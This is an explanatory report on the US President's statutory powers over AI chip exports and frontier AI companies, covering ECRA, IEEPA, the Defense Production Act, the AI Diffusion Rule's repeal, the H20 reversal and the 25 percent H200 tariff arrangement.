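# Presidential power over AI chip exports and frontier AI companies in the United States

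## Where the President's power over AI technology comes from

Presidents act on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through three statutes that Congress passed for other purposes: the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) and the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). No single American law puts the President in charge of AI. Together, the three statutes let a President decide which countries may buy the specialized chips that train and run AI models, block dealings between American technology companies and foreigners, and order companies to do government work ahead of their other business. The companies subject to these powers include chip designers such as Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), cloud providers that rent out computing power, and frontier labs, which train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google,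 Meta and OpenAI.

Most of the disputes over these powers date from 2025 and 2026. They raise an old question about what stops a President who uses a broad power on impulse or for personal gain.

### How Congress handed the power over

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. The President commands the armed forces and conducts diplomacy, but neither role carries a general right to license or forbid trade. A President who blocks a chip sale is therefore nearly always using power that Congress has delegated by statute.

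The Supreme Court lets Congress delegate a great deal of power to the President. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who receives the power, but the Court has rarely found one too vague. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, describes how the current justices disagree about whether such delegation is wise. Justice Elena Kagan holds that Congress often has good reason to leave the executive branch room to respond to unforeseeable events. Chips are an example, since Congress could hardly pass a new law each time Nvidia released a faster product. Justice Neil Gorsuch answers that legislation is slow by design, because it draws on the judgment of many representatives and "not just that of one faction or man".

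The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax on exports, so Congress cannot authorize the President to impose one.

### The three statutes

The table compares the statutes on the points that matter most for AI. It lists the civil penalties as written in the statutes, but the government raises these amounts each year for inflation.

| Statute | What triggers it | Whom it reaches | Does it expire? | Penalties |
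|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECRA | No emergency needed; the President controls goods and technology with both civilian and military uses | Chip makers, foreign buyers and resellers; cloud providers and frontier labs when they send controlled items abroad | No | Civil: $300,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and loss of export privileges. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
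| IEEPA | The President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | Chip makers, cloud providers and frontier labs in their dealings with foreigners; foreign buyers with property or business in the US | The statute does not; each emergency ends after a year unless the President renews it | Civil: $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Criminal: up to $1 million and 20 years in prison |
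| DPA | For priority orders, the President "deems" them "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Companies in the US, including chip makers, cloud providers and frontier labs; not foreign buyers as such | Most of it, on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it | For disobeying a priority order or a demand for information: up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |

The executive branch usually controls chip exports through the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides who needs an export license, which is the government's permission to ship an item to a given customer or country. For a chip maker, the worst penalty is probably losing its export privileges, which could close most of its foreign markets at once.

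IEEPA reaches further into finance and services. In January 2021, for instance, President Trump used it to order rules that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The President must declare an emergency to use IEEPA, but can do so alone, and courts have been reluctant to second-guess the declaration.

The DPA applies to companies in the United States. Congress passed it for the Korean War, and *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, reports that later administrations have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to baby formula deliveries. In April 2026 President Trump invoked its financing powers for natural gas. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense"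 until the law became a general tool of economic intervention. Grabow has a point about the wording, which lets the President judge what counts as national defense. By February 2026 the law had become part of a confrontation between the Pentagon and the frontier lab Anthropic, which Grantham-Philips (2026) covered in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. A $10,000 fine would matter little to such a company, but possible prison terms for its executives would matter more, as would a court order to comply, which the DPA also lets the government seek.

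### Why chips give leverage over AI

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. A handful of American companies design the best of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. A government that can interrupt the supply can slow down a foreign AI developer even if it has no control over the developer's software, staff or data.

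US export rules can cover chips made abroad because the rules follow the product wherever it goes. In ECRA, Congress told the President to control exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, whether the seller is American or foreign. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) adds that a foreign-made item falls under the controls if it contains more than a minimal share of American content. BIS also controls certain items that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. A distributor in Southeast Asia who resells a controlled Nvidia chip to a Chinese buyer may therefore need a US license, even if the chip has never been in the United States.

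The President has less leverage over the use of chips than over their shipment. BIS has generally treated remote access to a data center as a service, not an export of the hardware, so a foreign developer can sometimes rent computing time on chips it is not allowed to buy. That gap is one reason cloud providers come up so often in disputes about export rules. The leverage also lasts only while buyers have no good substitute from another country.

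### Youngstown and the three categories of presidential power

Judges assess a President's claim to power with a method that comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to close the country's steel mills, and President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize them and keep them running. Congress had considered and rejected such a seizure power in 1947. The DPA contained a procedure for taking private property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, eight weeks after the seizure.

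Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result in a separate opinion that sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about them. The Court later adopted his opinion as its usual framework.

The President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, because it then combines the President's own authority with everything Congress can delegate. For example, Congress left the choice of review policy for chip exports to the executive branch, and in January 2026 BIS changed its policy on exports to China of the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip. BIS had previously applied a presumption of denial, under which it refuses a license unless there is a strong reason to grant one. The new rule provides for case-by-case review.

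**Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. Suppose a President, citing only constitutional powers, told a frontier lab to keep a new model from American customers. Nothing would leave the country, so ECRA would not apply, and no statute settles whether a President may give such an order. Congress's inaction could then count in the President's favor. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), a case about claims against Iran, the Court treated a long history of congressional acquiescence as a form of consent.

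**Congress has forbidden the act, openly or by implication.** The President's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and Jackson placed the steel seizure in this category. Billing Nvidia for a license to export H200 chips would also belong here, because ECRA bans fees "in connection with" license applications. The Trump administration instead put a 25 percent import tariff on the chips under a separate trade law, and the Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether that avoids the ban.

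The H200 shows that one sale can involve both an authorized act and an arguably forbidden one. In most AI disputes, though, the framework restrains a President less than the steel case might suggest. Truman lost because he had no statute to rely on. A President who wants to restrict chips has three, all written in broad terms, and can usually claim to be doing what Congress authorized. The dispute is then over how generously judges should read the statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear words from Congress before they find a delegation of vast economic or political significance. But a challenge on those grounds may never reach a court willing to hear it, because ECRA exempts most export decisions from the ordinary review of agency action.

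### Chadha and the arithmetic of a veto

Congress once wrote a "legislative veto" into many statutes as an easy way to supervise the powers it delegated. The veto let one or both houses cancel an executive decision by their own vote. The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration authorities had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives voted to cancel the suspension, as the statute allowed. The Court held that vote unconstitutional because Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the President, like any other law.

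The ruling also affected emergency powers. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by a resolution that did not go to the President. In 1985 Congress replaced this with a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

Congress can undo an executive action only with the signature of the President who took it or a two-thirds vote in each house. At full attendance, two-thirds is 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators, so 34 senators can sustain a veto even if every representative votes to override it. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the override got 248 votes in the House, short of the 286 needed for two-thirds of those cast.

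Elections have a limited effect on this. Democrats take over in Congress in January 2027, according to Marketplace's *Congress returns to Washington after the "blue wave." What's on the docket?* (2026). Yet a party with a bare majority of 218 in the House would still need 72 votes from the other party to override a veto. Margins that large do occur, mostly on bills that neither party wants to see fail. The stopgap spending law of September 2026 passed the Senate by 90 to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026).

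All this favors whoever acts first, and the President can act in a day. Opponents in Congress have to draft a bill, usually find 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and then override the President's veto. Courts can be faster, but the steel case was unusually quick. The Supreme Court struck down President Trump's IEEPA tariffs in February 2026, about a year after the first of them took effect. Delay matters more when the President allows exports than when he bans them. If a court or Congress lifts an export ban after six months, sales can resume, though the company may have lost customers. Blocking a permission after six months won't bring back the chips already shipped to foreign data centers.

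The justices have begun to argue about whether this imbalance should affect how they read statutes. In the tariff case, a brief from outside parties urged the Court to consider that Congress can rarely take back a delegated power over a veto. Dreeben reports that Gorsuch was receptive. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that Congress has other means, including control of spending, the confirmation of officials and ordinary political bargaining. Those means can make a decision harder for a President to make or sustain, but they do not cancel it.

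A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it. Congress can then take a power back by doing nothing, and a President who wants to keep it has to ask for a renewal. Of the three statutes, only the DPA has such a clause, and its record is discouraging because Congress has renewed the expiring parts at least 53 times since 1950. They lapsed in October and November 2025, after which Congress extended them to January 30, 2026, then to September 30, and then, in section 2004 of the stopgap law, to December 11. Section 2004, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes only the expiration date in the Act.

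The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes H.R. 7688, a pending bill that would let a President issue priority orders only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill. This limit would be modest, because the President is the one who declares national emergencies.

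### Abrupt and self-serving use

A President can stay within a statute and still misuse it. This report applies two tests to each of the following cases to help distinguish the ways this happens.

In this report, a use of power is *abrupt* if the government reverses its policy without notice to the people affected, or without stated reasons. Dates and documents usually show whether a reversal was abrupt, because they record the previous policy, how much warning companies had, and whether officials published an explanation. Acting without notice does not by itself prove abuse, since a month's warning of a chip ban would give foreign buyers a month to stockpile. Withholding the reasons once the ban is in force is harder to justify, unless they depend on secret intelligence.

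In this report, a use of presidential power is *self-serving* if it is meant to profit the President's family or associates, give the President's party an advantage, or punish a company that has criticized the government. This is much harder to establish, because officials seldom admit to such a motive and almost any decision about advanced chips has some plausible link to national security. The evidence is mostly indirect, such as who gained and when, what officials said at the time, and whether the government treated similar companies alike.

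The law treats abrupt decisions and improper motives differently. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions, normally requires notice and reasons, but export rules are largely exempt. Judges are reluctant to examine motive when a President invokes national security, unless a company can show that the government punished it for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Rules against abrupt decisions would not stop a President with a private interest who took months to decide, consulted widely and published careful reasons.

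## How quickly chip export rules can change: the AI Diffusion Rule and the H20 chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security can tighten or loosen a chip control overnight. It cites the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from public notice and comment even in routine notices, such as *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). In May 2025 the bureau abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, by press release. Between April and July that year, the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and then agreed to let them resume.

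### How ECRA controls a chip

The process starts with the Commerce Control List, where BIS describes items by what they can do. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which an exporter calculates by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the values it works on. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training AI models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Since October 2023, the upper category of controlled chips has started at a TPP of 4,800 and a lower one at 2,400. BIS also looks at performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area, so that designers can't escape the limits by splitting a large chip into several small ones.

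Exporters need a license to send a chip on the list to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one to sell the chip to a company elsewhere if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

The exporter applies to BIS, which shares the application with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under a 1995 executive order, those departments have 30 days to make a recommendation, and the whole process should take no more than 90 days. If they disagree, the dispute can move up from a committee of officials to cabinet level and finally to the President. The departments can delay a license, but they can't block one the President wants to grant.

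Some controls apply to particular buyers, whatever the product. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and other parties that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and exporters usually need a license to send them anything under BIS's jurisdiction, even ordinary goods. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury decide who goes on the list. They can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney, 2025) criticizes these listings because they often lack transparency and companies wait a long time for a review.

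The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies export controls to chips made abroad through a foreign direct product rule. The rule covers a chip if it meets the performance thresholds and the factory that made it used certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment, so few leading chips fall outside the rule. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment.

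### "Is informed" letters

BIS can stop a sale without changing its published rules. Its regulations let it tell a single company that a particular product, customer or destination now requires a license because of the risk that the goods will go to a prohibited use. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. Officials can also give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

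The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the notice. BIS does not have to publish the letter, and a competitor with a similar product may not know about it. The public often finds out only because a publicly traded company has to tell its investors about a large loss.

Administrations of both parties have used these letters. In August 2022 the Biden administration sent them to Nvidia and AMD to stop sales of their best AI chips to China, and about six weeks later BIS published general rules covering such chips. Used this way, a letter prevents a rush of orders while officials write the rule, but the regulations don't require BIS to follow a letter with a rule.

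### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. Earlier chip rules had focused on China and a limited number of other countries. The new rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) summarizes the three resulting groups of countries.

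| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom | No national quota |
| Middle group | About 120 | National quotas, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centers |
| Adversaries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Barred |

The standard quota for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A single buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using any of its country's quota. Cloud companies that met security standards could apply for permission to build larger sites. The American ones had to keep at least half of their advanced computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of close allies.

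The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a country without enough chips to train a leading model could still benefit from stealing or buying one. BIS created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. About 30,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could perform that many operations in about three months. The control applied only to closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and it exempted any that were less powerful than the best model with published weights.

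The rule took legal effect immediately, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it and a year to meet some of the security requirements. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and several allied governments disliked their place in the middle group.

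### Repeal by press release

On May 13, 2025, two days before that date, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement. The older restrictions on China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries remained, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.

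Commerce released the announcement in two versions. On the web page it "announced" a rescission of the rule, while in the PDF it "initiated" one. The difference became important when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the department had followed the law. Commerce told the GAO that it had only begun to repeal the rule and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

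The repeal then stalled. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to the government's published agenda, BIS had meant to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule, so companies could not assume that BIS would repeal all of it.

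The GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision of May 12, 2026, found that Commerce's announcement was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Commerce had not sent this one. The department argued that it had only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion. The GAO accepted that agencies can set priorities, but said that suspending everyone's license requirements was different. It also quoted Commerce's prediction of a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". The GAO's argument is stronger, because Commerce plainly meant companies to act as if the Diffusion Rule no longer existed.

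The finding had little practical force, since the GAO can't compel a department to do anything. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record on May 18, which the Senate has treated in other cases as starting the period for a fast-track vote. But President Trump could have vetoed a joint resolution of disapproval. The decision rested partly on Commerce having used its own statutory authority and not just passed on an act of the President, so a direct presidential order might have avoided the Congressional Review Act altogether.

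Companies still faced some legal risk. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, advised exporters to keep checking their deals against the Diffusion Rule, because it remained formally in force and the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A prosecution would have looked unfair after such a public promise, but it was not clear that the promise bound a later administration.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, 18 months after the press release. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which made the repeal, states that the rule "has never been enforced". Most of the rule is now gone, including the quotas. BIS kept a few parts, including the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*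 (2026).

No export control now applies specifically to model weights, because the November rule removed entry 4E091. A frontier lab therefore no longer needs an export license just because its model passed a certain amount of training. Weights can still come under other controls. A company would probably need a license to send private weights to a party on the Entity List, and BIS could use an "is informed" letter if it saw a risk of military use. Some chip licenses also carry conditions about weights. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that applicants under the January 2026 rule for the H200 must verify that customers renting out AI services won't transfer model weights without disclosing it.

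The November rule also added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. It covers overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces BIS's older, more lenient position on remote access to a 2009 advisory opinion. BIS narrowed that position with a rule that took effect the day it was published, although data centers already serving such customers got 90 days to obtain a license.

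### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just within the October 2023 export limits. The chip performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, below the threshold of 2,400. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and fast memory is especially useful for running a trained model.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips). Nvidia said in a filing to investors that the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer (NVIDIA, 2025). On April 14, officials added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

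The concern had some basis. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that said the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely" in breach of existing controls on supercomputers. The group made a similar allegation about the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. If the group was right, the government had a good reason to act, though the chip's performance had not changed since BIS allowed its sale.

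Nvidia had stock and supplier commitments for a product it could no longer sell in its intended market. It first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion in the quarter that ended on April 27 (NVIDIA, 2025). The H20 brought in $4.6 billion during the same quarter, about a tenth of the company's revenue.

The government reversed course in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and members of Congress, and the company then said it would be able to get licenses after all. Axios reported that the White House did not confirm this but referred reporters to remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick had told CNBC that the United States wanted China to keep relying on American technology, and that the chip on offer was only Nvidia's "fourth best".

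A serious argument for Lutnick's position is that Chinese developers who can't buy American chips have more reason to buy from Huawei and to write their software for its products. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an industry think tank, told Axios that blocking a chip designed to comply with the rules had sent the wrong signal to companies. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the sales would solve "China's biggest bottleneck on AI development". His group considered the H20 one of the best chips available for running models, which makes its rank among Nvidia's products a poor guide to its value in China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, had supported the April restriction and said he would ask Commerce for an explanation.

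Lutnick's remarks, as Axios quoted them, did not mention supercomputers. The two decisions would be consistent if the government believed that licenses would let it choose safe customers. But the public got a one-sentence reason for the restriction from Nvidia's filing and a different reason for lifting it from a television interview. By this report's test, the July reversal was abrupt.

Sales did not recover quickly. In its August filing, quoted in Capital Brief (2025), Nvidia said that the government had granted some licenses that month but that the company had not yet shipped any chips under them. By then officials also expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue, which raised separate legal questions.

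### Is the speed justified?

The best argument for acting without notice is that buyers could otherwise stockpile chips before a restriction takes effect. Before the April restriction, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had been increasing their H20 orders because of demand for DeepSeek's models, as Nellis reported for Reuters.

Technology and smuggling routes also change faster than ordinary rulemaking. Chip designers can see from a published threshold exactly what they may sell, and the H20 was a predictable response to the 2023 threshold. Once BIS restricts shipments to one country, resellers can move to another, or a Chinese developer can rent computing power abroad. The November 2026 rule responds to this problem by letting the Commerce Secretary, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, add a country to the five that need licenses.

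These arguments justify sudden restrictions much better than sudden permissions. Buyers have no reason to stockpile chips before a decision to allow more sales. BIS could have taken comments on the Diffusion Rule's repeal while postponing the compliance date, and it could have published its reasons for licensing the H20 before the first shipment. The main drawback would have been some lost sales in the meantime.

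Frequent reversals are expensive for companies and allied governments. A data center takes years to plan and build, but between January 2025 and November 2026 a developer in Malaysia faced a national quota, then received a promise that it would not be enforced, and then faced a new license requirement with an exemption for American competitors. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* anticipated after the May announcement that new restrictions might give the United States leverage in trade talks. That leverage may be useful to a President, but frequent rule changes give other countries a reason to look for suppliers with more stable terms.

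The rules for Chinese-owned companies outside China were also confusing. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that such companies need a license for advanced chips wherever they are. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that some Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licenses before then. It also reports that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap in the rules.

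BIS has also changed course on the Entity List. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, which meant exporters had to check who owned their customers. In November 2025 it suspended that rule for a year. On the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

Moloney suggests that BIS give companies on the Entity List factual reasons for their listing and cite the part of ECRA it relies on. The same practice would suit "is informed" letters. BIS could act first and publish a short explanation a few weeks later, leaving out any intelligence sources. This would preserve surprise but still make it harder to reverse a decision without saying what had changed.

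### Do ECRA's policy statements bind the President?

ECRA opens with ten statements of policy. One is that the United States should use export controls only after fully considering the effect on its economy, and only as far as necessary for certain security and foreign policy goals. Others concern military superiority, human rights, cooperation with allies and American leadership in technology. Congress also called for an export control system that is "transparent, predictable" and timely, which is hard to reconcile with the history of the H20.

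None of these statements directly binds the President. Congress wrote them as general goals and did not rank them or provide a way to enforce them. A President can cite military superiority to restrict the H20 or technological leadership to allow it.

The statement on weapons proliferation, terrorism, hostile military programs and attacks on critical infrastructure comes closest to a legal limit. A separate provision of ECRA directs Commerce to keep the Entity List "pursuant to" that policy, so a company could argue that BIS may not list it for an unrelated reason. But Moloney expects courts to uphold broad readings of national security. The provision also covers only the Entity List, so it would not have helped anyone who objected to the H20 decisions or to the end of the Diffusion Rule.

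ECRA's operative sections are firmer. Commerce "shall" consult State, Defense and Energy, and it must keep the public informed of changes in policy. But Congress set no deadline for informing the public, and a company asking a court to enforce either duty would first have to overcome ECRA's limits on judicial review. The duty to consult also does not determine who makes the decision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November 2026 rule, described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's own security staff.

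## Payment in return for permission to sell AI chips to China

In August 2025 the Trump administration began asking for money in return for permission to sell AI chips to China. It first asked for 15 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's H20, a chip whose sale to China the government had restricted in April and agreed to allow again in July. In December it extended the arrangement to the much more powerful H200 and raised the share to 25 percent. No statute plainly lets a President sell export permissions.

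### From 15 percent to 25 percent

President Trump confirmed in August 2025 that Nvidia would pay the 15 percent, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. Nvidia, however, told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the money but that the government had published no regulation requiring it, according to VectorShift's *2026 Q2 summary*. Fortune (2025) quoted Colette Kress, then the company's finance chief, as saying, "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy."

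The arrangement was an understanding between officials and Nvidia. Nvidia could have refused to pay without breaking any published rule, but it would still have needed the same officials to approve its next license. The sum involved turned out to be small. By late October 2025 Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from licensed H20 sales, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025), and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

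On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would take 25 percent. He did not specify 25 percent of what. He added that "the same approach" would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. The White House then explained that the chips would pass through the United States for a security review on their way from Taiwan, and that the government would collect its share as an import tariff.

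The administration carried this out in January 2026 with two measures. On January 13, BIS issued a rule that moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. On January 14, Trump signed Proclamation 11002, which used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 to put a 25 percent tariff on the same class of chips. Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. Both measures took effect on January 15, and the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that they used the same performance thresholds. But the BIS rule contains nothing about a payment, and the body of the proclamation contains nothing about China or export licenses.

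The H200 decision was less abrupt than the H20 reversal. Five weeks passed between the announcement and the rule. BIS published its conditions along with some reasons, but it did not take public comments.

### What the January rule requires

The new review policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if they were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for data centers exceed both limits.

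The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps exports of each chip to China and Macau. The total computing power that a company sends there in a given chip may not exceed half of what it has shipped in that chip to American customers for use in the United States. If those customers had bought 400,000 H200s since the chip went on sale, Nvidia could export up to 200,000. Because the cap counts all past American sales, it would still allow large exports of a popular chip after American buyers had moved on to a newer one.

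The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

Several more conditions concern the buyer:

- The chips may not go to a military or military-intelligence user, to a weapons program or to a company on the Entity List, and none of these may use them remotely.
- The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers and how it physically protects the chips.
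- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.

These checks depend heavily on what a Chinese company tells an American seller. BIS promised to verify the certifications routinely, by any methods it considers appropriate, but it has limited means of inspecting a data center in China.

Before the chips leave the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm that they perform as the application describes. The laboratory can test a sample from each batch, and it cannot have a financial stake in the sale. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", which would suspend the lenient review policy for each exporter using that laboratory until the exporter found another.

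Only exports from the United States qualify. Applications to ship the same chips to China from another country still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Covington pointed out in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to be shipped to the United States before they can go to customers in China.

### One shipment from Taiwan to China

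Suppose Nvidia sells 1,000 H200s to an approved buyer in Shenzhen at an illustrative price of $30,000 each, or $30 million in all.

1. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, makes the H200s.
2. Nvidia applies to BIS for an export license and submits its certifications about supply, volume and the buyer.
3. Nvidia imports the chips into the United States and pays a tariff of 25 percent of their customs value. If that value equals the sale price, the tariff is $7.5 million.
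4. The laboratory tests a sample and certifies the results.
5. Nvidia gives BIS the certificate and, once it has the license, ships the chips to Shenzhen.

Nvidia keeps $22.5 million before its other costs. A 25 percent tariff would amount to less than a quarter of the revenue if Nvidia could declare a customs value below the final sale price.

Importers who re-export goods can normally get a refund of nearly all the duty, known as drawback. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), bans these refunds. Trump's steel and aluminum tariffs also banned them, so the ban isn't by itself evidence that this tariff's design is unusual.

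More tellingly, the BIS rule requires the laboratory to do its testing inside "the customs territory of the United States". This seems to exclude foreign-trade zones, which are sites on American soil that tariff law treats as outside the customs territory. Companies can often avoid duty on goods that are only passing through the country by keeping them in these zones, and a laboratory could measure a chip's performance just as well there.

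The table compares the shipment with other ways of selling the same 1,000 chips.

| Route | Export license | Tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to China through an American laboratory | Case-by-case review | $7.5 million |
| Taiwan directly to China | Presumption of denial | None |
| Taiwan to an American data center | None needed | None, because the use is exempt |
| An American factory to China | Case-by-case review | None |

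The last route is hypothetical for now, since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan.

### Does Section 232 allow the tariff?

The Congressional Research Service examined three legal objections to the arrangement in March 2026 and reached no firm conclusion on any of them.

The first objection is that Section 232 lets a President adjust imports, and that this tariff has another purpose. Proclamation 11002 exempts chips for American data centers, startups, research, repairs, consumer products, other civilian industry and government. The Commerce Secretary can add further exemptions. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), by White & Case, another law firm, described the tariff as falling on chips "not intended for use in the United States". Most of those chips enter the country only because BIS requires them to be tested there. Critics can therefore argue that the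 government was, in the Congressional Research Service's phrase, "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

The official findings don't fit the tariff well either. The Commerce Secretary reported that the United States fully makes only about 10 percent of the chips it needs and depends too much on foreign suppliers. Taxing chips that stop briefly at a laboratory does little to change that. The Secretary also delivered the report only on December 22, 2025, two weeks after Trump had announced the 25 percent payment and four months after news of the H20 arrangement.

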